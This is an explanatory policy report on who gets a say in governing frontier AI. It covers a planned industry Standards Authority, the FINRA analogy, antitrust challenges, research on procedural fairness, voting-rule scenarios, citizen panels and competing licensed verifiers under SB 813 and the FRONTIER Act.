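| Funding | Fees from member firms | Mostly industry | No arrangement reported |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Leaders under discussion |
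| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, by law | Frontier developers, at first voluntarily | Membership unsettled |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release without passing | Not set out |

FINRA reserves some board seats by firm size. Small firms, with up to 150 licensed staff, elect three governors. Firms with 151 to 499 elect one, and larger firms elect three. Three more industry governors come from particular kinds of business. About nine in ten member firms are small, so they have far fewer seats than a split by number of firms would give them, but many more than they would have if votes depended on staff or revenue.

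Not all small firms welcomed the arrangement. FINRA was formed in 2007 by merging NASD, the brokers' previous regulator, with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. Under NASD, each firm had one vote on every open seat, and small firms gave that up in return for the reserved seats and a payment of $35,000 per firm. One of them, Standard Investment Chartered, sued NASD, alleging that it had misled members about how large the payment could have been. An appeals court ruled against the firm in 2011 because a regulator carrying out its official functions is immune from such claims.

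FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and about 3,300 at the end of 2023. If nine in ten were small at both dates, it lost some 1,500 small firms. Three seats on the board evidently did not prevent this decline, but the decline does not show that FINRA drove the firms out. The financial crisis began soon after the merger, trading commissions collapsed, and some brokers became investment advisers, whom FINRA does not supervise.

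The AI plan copies the industry's role in FINRA more closely than the government's. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought a body inspired by FINRA and answerable to the SEC could be a reasonable solution. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the US standards institute on AI. They were writing about the July proposal, which had a public supervisor, but they still doubted that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They also warned that FINRA's majority of public governors does not rule out conflicts of interest, because those governors can acquire their own.

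FINRA's practice of reserving seats by firm size would also be hard to copy. Its members include thousands of small brokers who have to follow its rules, but an authority for frontier AI might have fewer than ten members, all of them large. Most of the smaller companies affected would not be members, and neither would the people on whom employers and hospitals use the models, so reserving a seat for the smallest member would not help either group.

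### Gomez's charge of a cartel

Gomez published his objection in an essay on Cohere's website on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay and eleven days before the details of the Standards Authority came out. He was therefore attacking Amodei's call for coordination, which included a request for a narrow exemption from competition law. Gomez called the largest developers "a cartel by any other name" and accused them of using fear to win the right to make rules for everybody.

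Besides the credit-rating firms, he cited European car makers. By his account, they won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who could sell and service them. The comparison is good in that safety does matter in brake repair. It also shows how a reasonable concern about incompetent garages can turn into control over all garages.

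"Cartel" normally means a group of competitors that fixes prices or limits what its members produce. Three companies that agree to use the same test for biological weapons do neither, but if they agreed to improve their models more slowly, they would be limiting something customers pay for. Gomez's word therefore fits a joint slowdown better than it fits a standards body, and much of the argument since September has confused the two.

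The developers have several replies. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework, but that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). Hassabis's proposal contained protections that should appeal to Gomez. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, and open-source developers would have a place. Frontier developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model on the questions.

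These are serious answers to the charge, but they were part of the July proposal. The reports on the Standards Authority do not say whether the independent majority or the open-source seats were kept when the government dropped out. Without a supervisor, the founders could also change the board's membership later.

The objection still has some force even though Cohere might be exempt from the tests altogether. Hassabis told Axios that being a tested frontier laboratory would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Cohere sells to banks, telephone companies and defence ministries, whose buyers like certificates. If a bank has to choose between a certified model from Google and an exempt one from Cohere, Cohere could lose the sale because of its exemption. It would help if smaller developers could volunteer for the same test at a price they could afford.

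Gomez has more access than most smaller actors. According to Fortune, he spoke about the G7's discussions on AI in June 2026 and said leaders and AI executives largely agreed that democratic countries should coordinate on standards. He does not object to common rules as such. He told an investment summit in Toronto in September that solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation, the Canadian Press news agency reported. Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord that leaves six companies to run their own controls.

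### Who speaks for small firms

Companies outside the group of three have their own alliances, but many of these companies are not small. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a rival to the closed developers' plans. Microsoft has supported both sides, since it also helped found the Frontier Model Forum and its chief executive endorsed Hassabis's proposal.

Nvidia has an interest in open-weight models because companies that run their own models need chips. Start-ups that want to download a model instead of paying OpenAI for each use often share this interest. Cohere is not neutral on this question either, since Axios' *What they're saying* (2023) lists Nvidia among its investors.

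A dispute over open-weight models in July roughly shows how far the large and small firms agree. According to the AI Central blog post *Cui Bono*, a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter on 24 July against "premature restrictions" on such models. Its signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 in two weeks. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Cohere signed the letter. OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He wanted safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, whether or not people could download it.

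The Little Tech Association had sent the White House a separate letter two days earlier on behalf of 179 start-ups. It mainly wanted to keep access to foreign open-weight models, because many American firms depend on them as a cheaper alternative to the frontier companies' services. The larger coalition put more weight on American leadership in AI. Both groups opposed restrictions, so the start-ups lost little by having Nvidia on their side. That could change if a law restricted only foreign models, because a chip maker might accept such a law more readily than a start-up that had built its product on a Chinese model.

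The start-ups' letter also needs scrutiny. One of its 179 signatories was Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and, unlike the founder of a single company, can spread its losses over hundreds of them. A group that claims to speak for small firms would be more convincing if small firms elected its leaders and provided most of its budget, and if it had at some point opposed one of its large members.

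None of these alliances gives a seat to the job applicant or the patient, whose interests can conflict with a small vendor's.

### Two sets of signatures

Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had reportedly helped to stop the earlier plan for a regulator, both signed the White House accord of September. They may have found it easier to accept because it requires less and lets each company write its own minimum standards instead of following a rival's. The six signatories will hire outside auditors, but each also sets up its own internal team and controls. By the end of 2026 they have to announce how they will check that their models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and they promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

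In November, Cohere and Mistral signed the Paris call with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies Gomez had accused of forming a cartel two months earlier. The signatories promised independent testing, early warnings, and shutdowns when things go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, BetaKit reported. Gomez thus accepted coordination with his rivals when six governments were present and other companies could still join.

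That fits the idea that inclusion makes a rule more acceptable, but there are other possible explanations. Canada signed, and its government is putting money into Cohere, which would have made a refusal awkward. Signing was also easy, since nobody has said how the promises will be enforced. Companies can join whichever arrangements suit them. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but stayed out of the Paris call, and only OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in the accord, the call and the planned authority.

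China accepted neither the accord nor the call. Tom's Hardware reported that China Daily, a state newspaper, called the coordination Amodei proposed a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Amodei had written openly that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, so the newspaper had reason to suspect his motives. TechCentral notes that Hassabis wanted his standards to cover every frontier model but did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. Keeping them out of the US market would be one way, but it would have less effect on open-weight models, which people can copy from anywhere.

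According to Stan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, two days before the news of the Standards Authority. They were already asking for more than companies' own rules, and were not reacting to the authority.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a federal court in California. Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* (2026) says they want to represent all paying subscribers in the US. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) says the case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on the companies' public statements.

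The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict trade, but it does not stop four companies from independently deciding to slow down. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The plaintiffs have to show that these posts were part of an agreement, since a person can share an opinion without promising anything. Altman did promise to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic had offered them, but that is not a promise to slow down.

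The companies could not defend an actual pact just by showing that it made AI safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering might be dangerous. The court left it to Congress to decide whether competition harmed safety. The subscribers take the same position and do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules, as the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

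US competition officials are wary too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and that people could see it as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The Mercatus Center (2026), a market-oriented research group, is more relaxed about cooperation between competitors in general. It argued in a comment to the US competition agencies that such cooperation can cut costs and speed up innovation, and that the agencies should ask whether a project leads to higher prices, less output, exclusion or less innovation.

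A shared method for checking whether a model helps with a cyber attack would probably pass that test, but a certificate that only the founders' own models could earn would not. Courts have protected much of what the brokers' self-regulators do from competition law because the SEC oversees it. The Standards Authority has no public supervisor, so it could not count on the same protection.

The lawsuit is weak evidence that small firms feel excluded, since none of the plaintiffs is a small firm. A developer in Indian Head's position would have a different complaint, for example that its competitors had designed a test around their own models. Nobody can sue on those grounds until the authority has written a test.

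### Whether a say makes people accept a rule

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested how having a say affects whether people think a process is fair. Students did a scheduling task for which the experimenter set the target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only after hearing that it was final, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

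This is a reason to be cautious about judging a consultation by how satisfied the participants are. A standards body that had already settled its text could still make a charity feel better treated by listening to it politely. The effect may not last if the charity finds out, and a campaigner who attends meetings for three years has more chance of finding out than a student who does a task once in a laboratory.

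Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) describes a much larger experiment in Indonesia. Olken randomly assigned 49 villages to choose development projects, such as roads or wells, either at the usual meetings of local representatives or by direct vote. Villagers who could vote were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute to the project. Villages mostly chose similar projects under both systems, so the vote itself, rather than better projects, seems to explain most of the difference.

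Other researchers think that whether people accept a decision depends much less on procedure than on getting what they want. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and his co-authors reported experiments that varied both how a decision was made and whether people liked the result. Fair procedures increased acceptance somewhat, but a favourable result had by far the strongest effect. If that holds for companies, a seat on the board would not persuade Cohere to accept a test that its models failed.

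There is less evidence on AI. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues helped the donors, volunteers, staff and recipient groups of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, build an algorithm for deciding where each donation should go. Participants thought the process made the decisions fairer, but the study had no comparison group, and people who have spent hours building a system may be inclined to like it. The participants also knew a lot about moving food around a city, which makes the case closer to hiring software than to tests for biological weapons.

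Surveys mainly show that Americans distrust both industry and government on AI. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about six in ten adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed shared each doubt. An industry body therefore starts with little trust, and adding a government supervisor might not gain it much more. Pew did not ask whether giving seats to consumer groups would help.

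The most useful experiment would show people the same AI safety rule and tell them at random that developers, a government or a mixed group had written it. Nobody appears to have run it. Joseph Arvai's study of the nuclear generator on a spacecraft came close, and people preferred the version with public involvement. But such an experiment would measure the opinions of onlookers, while developers' decisions to comply also depend on other factors, such as cost and the chance of a fine.

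### Whether good results are enough

Some philosophers think people should have a say whether or not it makes them more content. Robert Dahl wrote in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. On this view, an applicant whom a hiring model rejects has a claim to some part in setting the rules for such models. The company cannot satisfy that claim by showing her an excellent test, even one she might well have chosen herself, if nobody asked her or anyone who represents her.

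The principle is difficult to apply to AI. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) points out that nobody knows who a decision will affect until they know the options and which one the group will choose. If the principle covers everyone who might be affected, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. That conclusion is not absurd for a model that could help start a pandemic, but a standards committee cannot include everyone, so somebody has to choose representatives, which reopens the dispute over who gets a seat.

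The opposing view is that a rule which prevents disasters needs no further justification. Few passengers have had a say in the rules for aircraft engines, and most are content to let engineers write them. If the Standards Authority's tests stopped a model from helping someone make a pathogen, the people whose lives were saved would have little reason to care who sat on its board. Waiting for a committee that everyone accepts might also take too long, since Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within a few years.

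However, a test's effect on total risk depends partly on how many developers accept and use it. Suppose ten developers each pose an equal risk. Three of them write a strict test that cuts the risk by 60% at any company that uses it, but only those three and two others use it, so total risk falls by 30%. If all ten instead help to write a weaker test that cuts the risk by 40%, and nine use it, total risk falls further, by 36%.

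The answer changes if the three authors account for 80% of the risk and the other seven developers share the rest equally. The strict test then cuts the total by about 51%, and the weaker one cuts it by 39% if the one developer that refuses is among the seven. These figures are invented, but they show that the two sides would need to settle how the risk is divided. If nearly all the danger comes from three companies, Cohere's approval of their test matters little. Hassabis himself told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber abilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in open-source models that no government controls. If he is right, the danger will spread to developers outside the founding group, and their cooperation will matter much more than it does today.

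A defence based on results also needs results that people can see. Passengers trust aircraft partly because crashes are rare and public. AI has no comparable record of disasters that a test prevented, and Nguyen and colleagues write that the science of testing frontier models is not settled. A year without a disaster might mean the authority's tests worked, or that no model was dangerous enough to need them. Until outsiders can tell the difference, they will have to judge the authority largely by who runs it and how.

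An organization with a good record can still lose its influence over others. The US aviation agency, Amodei's preferred model, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had relied on the agency's judgment for decades, but within days of the second crash they grounded the aircraft before it did.

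## Ways to give smaller actors influence, and their results

A charity can fail to influence a safety rule because it cannot afford to attend meetings, because the other members outvote it, or because nobody answers its comments. Each problem needs its own remedy, since a travel grant does little for a charity that loses every vote, and a charity that gains a vote can't make much use of it without money to pay someone to read the drafts.

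### Paying for seats and capping votes

The EU already gives grants to the consumer, union and small-business bodies on JTC 21. California ties such money more closely to influence. Its utilities commission can order a power company to repay a consumer group's costs of taking part in a case, but only if the group made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. This means the commission decides whether to repay groups that criticize it. Groups also have to pay their lawyers first and may get nothing back, which suits established groups better than new ones.

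Some of the best evidence on reserved posts comes from Indian villages, where the law reserves a third of council leaderships for women. *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), by Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, studied 265 councils in two states that had chosen the reserved villages at random. Councils with a reserved leadership spent more on what local women had complained about, such as drinking water. But these women led their councils, so the result may not apply to a charity that holds one of nine seats.

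The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards bodies, also normally bars any one interest from holding more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. For other standards, no interest may hold a majority. In Circular A-119, the White House budget office tells federal agencies to prefer standards from bodies that are open and balanced and allow appeals. An AI standards body controlled by frontier developers might therefore find it harder to get its standards into federal rules.

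A cap on any one interest's seats protects only the committee it applies to. One of the fire association's expert panels had approved plastic tubes for electrical wires, but steel-tube makers then packed the annual meeting. Someone also has to decide which interest each member represents. A consultant who works mostly for developers could sit as an independent expert, and an evaluator that depends on developers' contracts might vote with them.

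### A body of nine

Suppose a standards body has six frontier developers, one small firm, one civil society group and one evaluator. A text needs a simple majority of five votes, so five of the six developers can pass it without the other three members.

A two-thirds rule changes little, because it requires six votes and the developers have six, though all six must vote together. Under a three-quarters rule, they need seven votes and must win over at least one outsider.

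The body could instead cap every interest at three seats. It would then remove three developers and either shrink to six members or stay at nine by adding a second small firm, a second civil society group and a second evaluator.

The table assumes that each member votes independently, with a 90% chance of supporting a text its own side favours and a 30% chance of supporting one the other side favours. These figures are invented.

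| Rule | Votes needed | Can the developers pass a text alone? | Chance that the developers' text passes | Chance that the outsiders' text passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 of 9 | Yes, with one to spare | 95% | 49% |
| Two-thirds | 6 of 9 | Only if all six agree | 79% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 7 of 9 | No | 43% | 5% |
| Cap of three, six members | 4 of 6 | No | 53% | 53% |
| Cap of three, nine members | 5 of 9 | No | 49% | 95% |
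| Simple majority, with published dissent | 5 of 9 | Yes, with one to spare | 95% | 49% |

The three-quarters rule lets the outsiders block a text but makes it almost impossible for them to pass one, since they need four developers on their side instead of two. If no safety rule exists yet, any three members can prevent one, including three developers who don't want one. A charity that wants stricter testing might do better under a simple majority.

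Deadlock also delays adoption. If each round of drafting takes three months and the odds never change, the developers' text takes about three months on average to pass under a simple majority and seven under a three-quarters rule. With the cap it takes about six months, whichever size the body is. The outsiders' text would take more than four years under the three-quarters rule.

The outsiders may not vote together either. Developers who need one more vote will approach whoever asks for the least. They could offer the small firm an exemption for companies of its size and pass the text over the objections of the civil society group and the evaluator.

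The capped body of nine has the opposite weakness, because its six outsiders can approve a test that no developer knows how to run. If the body is voluntary, the developers may leave. The capped body of six can split three against three, so it would need a chair with a casting vote, and the members would then fight over who chairs.

Publishing dissent might add two weeks while the minority writes its statement, but it can't cause a deadlock or change who wins. The minority gains very little unless someone outside the body reads the statement, such as a regulator deciding whether to adopt the standard. For a voluntary body in a hurry, this is probably the easiest improvement in the table to make.

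### When consultation is only for show

Most smaller actors can give their views but have no vote. Organisers can make this input nearly worthless by inviting people after the main choices have been made, as happened with the civil society workshop on the EU code. They can also limit discussion to their own questions, or never explain what they did with the advice they received.

The EU AI Act's advisory forum was meant to give outsiders a more permanent role. According to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), it is the only formal body through which the Act guarantees that civil society can advise the AI Office and the AI Board, where member states sit. ECNL, which wrote the piece, is a non-profit that works on civil society law and has a staff member on the forum.

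The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants to serve two-year terms, renewable once. The EU's rights and cybersecurity agencies and three standards organisations, including CEN and CENELEC, are permanent members. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small firms and other companies, but doesn't specify how many seats each group gets.

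ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total, and thinks this is too few. The count is rough because it may miss university researchers, who are also non-commercial, and may include trade associations, which can register as non-profits while representing companies.

The forum's limited powers are a bigger problem than its membership. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, it may prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article doesn't explicitly allow it to issue unsolicited opinions, and nobody has to reply to the opinions it gives. By contrast, the Act's scientific panel of 60 experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model on its own initiative.

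The forum also started late. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. It announced them on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), and the EU's rights agency gave 19 June as the date of the first meeting (FRA, 2026). ECNL complains that the forum therefore missed the work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI, and the law that postponed the high-risk duties. Its members could still lobby on these separately, but not as a group.

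The forum's members elect two co-chairs, vote on their own rules of procedure and can set up sub-groups. They must also publish an annual report, which could list each piece of advice and what the Commission did with it. ECNL asked in July whether the Commission would treat the forum as "box-ticking", and the first report should help answer that.

### A duty to answer comments

American agencies have a stronger duty to reply. An agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments from anyone, and explain its final choice. If it ignores a significant objection, a court can send the rule back. A well-argued letter from a two-person charity therefore has some legal weight. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier AI that Congress has not passed, would apply this procedure to every regulation made under it.

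ANSI has a similar requirement for private standards bodies. A committee must consider each objection, give the objector its reasons in writing, and explain how to appeal. It must also show unresolved objections to its voting members, who can then change their votes. If the chairs of the EU code had worked this way, researchers would know much more about whose "stakeholder feedback" changed the text.

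Requiring agencies to reply to comments does not guarantee every commenter equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared almost 1,700 comments with changes to more than 30 American rules. Agencies tended to move their final rules towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other commenters wanted. Businesses may have sent better technical evidence, or officials may have cared more about their objections.

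Anyone can also flood an open consultation with comments. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student used software to send over seven million of them. Language models make fake comments easier to produce and harder to spot. An agency can limit the damage by answering each distinct argument once, however many people send it, but someone still has to sort the arguments.

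### Lighter duties and shared tests

Voting rules do not help a small developer that cannot afford to comply. The usual remedy is to scale duties to a developer's size, and the FRONTIER Act would do so in three tiers. Any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold used in California and New York would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both measured over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier.

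Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that this would spare start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape", and it probably would. But a company has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model that becomes cheap to train might never be subject to the heavier duties.

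Shared tools reduce the cost of testing. If 20 small firms each need a test for hiring bias that costs $1 million to build, sharing one would reduce the cost to $50,000 each. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on models. A firm still has to pay someone who understands the results, and nobody appears to have measured how much such tools save small developers. Firms that share a test also share its blind spots, so if it leaves out discrimination by postcode, all 20 will miss it.

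Regulators can also set up a regulatory sandbox, where a small firm can try a product under supervision before the full rules apply. The UK's financial regulator opened one in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Giulio Cornelli and co-authors, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it than comparable firms did. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up sandboxes for AI, normally free for small firms. The British result suggests these could help small firms survive, but it measures investors' confidence and doesn't show whether the products became safer.

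### Citizen panels

A job applicant has no product to test and seldom belongs to a group with a seat. Citizen panels try to include such people by choosing members at random, perhaps 100 of them, to resemble the population in age, sex and region. The organisers pay the members' expenses, and the members question experts over several weekends before voting on recommendations. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution reached more people, but they voted online without this kind of preparation.

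Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and was chaired by a judge, recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters removed the constitutional ban the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. When the citizens met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

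*Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (OECD, 2020) collected almost 300 cases of citizen panels advising public authorities, but had information on the outcomes of only 55. In 76% of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. This is encouraging, but the figure may be too high, because an authority that ignored its panel has less reason to keep records.

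In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked a panel of 50 members of the British public to consider face recognition and similar technology. The panel called for new legislation and an independent oversight body. The institute could publish these recommendations but could not make the government respond. A panel works better if the body making the decision agrees beforehand to answer publicly by a fixed date.

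Panels of randomly selected citizens are better suited to questions about values, such as how much unfairness in hiring is tolerable, than to technical questions. On technical questions, the panelists depend almost entirely on the experts they hear, so whoever chooses those experts has a great deal of influence.

### Challenging a decision afterwards

People who had no say in a rule may still be able to challenge it in court. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined residents' data to look for likely welfare fraud. Civil society groups brought the case, and the union federation FNV joined it. The court found the law behind the system did not adequately protect people's privacy.

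Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, won a case on public access to standards. In 2018 they asked the European Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that the public had an overriding interest in seeing them, because such standards are part of EU law. The ruling should also help small developers who want to read EN 18286 without paying.

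That case took more than five years, longer than JTC 21 needed to write the AI standard. Like any later review, a legal challenge comes too late if the harm is irreversible. It also requires lawyers, so large companies can bring one more easily than charities can.

The right to challenge decisions may not extend to charities. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court. The summary mentions no similar right for a charity that thinks the secretary should have suspended a model but didn't. A charity that suspected a developer of blacking out too much of a published assessment would have to persuade a state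 attorney general or a federal official to ask for a review.

### Licensing competing verifiers

Independent evaluators mostly test closed models by invitation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose turning such evaluators into something closer to private regulators. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules quickly, and that industry bodies have no democratic authority to settle questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation.

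Under their plan, a government sets the result it wants, for example that hiring software must not discriminate unjustifiably against protected groups. Private firms work out how to achieve it and apply for a licence to act as regulators. The government checks the regulators' results, and companies that use AI must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods. A small country could license a regulator that already works elsewhere instead of building its own.

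Gillian Hadfield is an academic, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer. They first published the idea in 2019, and two American texts now contain parts of it.

| Feature | Hadfield and Clark's plan | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a verifier | Companies the government chooses to regulate | Nobody | Very large frontier developers |
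| Goal | Results set by the government | No single goal; a state agency sets criteria for verifiers | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Who picks the verifier | The company | The company | The developer |
| When a verifier can lose its status | When it fails to deliver the required results | For conflicts of interest, false statements, poor security and similar faults | When models it assessed fall short of the goal and it gave no adequate warning, among other grounds |
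| Status in early December 2026 | Academic proposal | Signed on 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Not passed, and under revision |

The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly says that no developer has to hire a verifier. The law offers a milder incentive instead. If a developer is sued over harm, it can show the court an audit done to a recognised standard, which is relevant but does not settle the case. An earlier version would have created a state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

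The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has to consult start-ups, unions and consumer groups only "as appropriate", so the law guarantees them much less than it guarantees the engineers. The state passed AB 1405 on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). That law creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported.

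The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say in writing what it will do about each recommended correction, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether that is enough. This would greatly increase the power of an evaluator used to waiting for an invitation. A university group too small for a licence could work as a subcontractor, though it would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

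These verifiers would look only at catastrophic risks, but the plan probably works best for everyday harms, because a government can measure them. For example, it can count how often hiring software rejects equally qualified people. To compare verifiers by their results on catastrophic risks, it would have to wait for several pandemics. The bill would let officials revoke a licence before any disaster, but they would then have to judge the verifier's methods themselves, which takes the technical skill that governments are assumed to lack.

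Competition among verifiers can also backfire if companies shop for a lenient one. Fathom, the group behind SB 813, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". But the market would be tiny. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income, so each verifier would feel some pressure to be lenient.

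An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when they are chosen, paid and checked independently of the companies they audit. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of these plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

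Neither American text copies this arrangement. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result but lets verifiers charge market rates to the companies they assess. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and requires a yearly report to Congress on whether they have remained so, but developers would still choose their own verifiers. Adding a central fund would be fairly simple. Rechecking would be harder, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas they seldom disagree about smoke levels.

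The bill's future is uncertain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The July text would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

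Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a new version of the bill that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

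### Reasons to turn down a seat

Some groups would do better not to take part. As in Arvai's experiment with the nuclear generator, people may approve of a rule more readily because a charity is listed as a participant, even if the charity tried and failed to change the rule. The charity's staff also lose time and may have to keep quiet about what they heard.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013 to oppose a standard for copy protection in web browsers. When it could not stop the work, it proposed as a compromise that members promise not to sue people who bypassed the protection for lawful reasons, such as looking for security flaws. The consortium's leaders declined to require this promise. EFF appealed to the full membership in 2017, lost by 108 votes to 57 with 20 abstentions, and then resigned.

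EFF's seat had some value, because the appeal vote put 57 objections on record and showed that the standard did not have general support. EFF could not have forced that vote from outside. But the consortium could reply that its fiercest critic had used every stage of a fair procedure and lost. A charity invited by the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could reduce this risk by asking, before it accepts, for the right to publish its dissent alongside the text and the right to take its name off.
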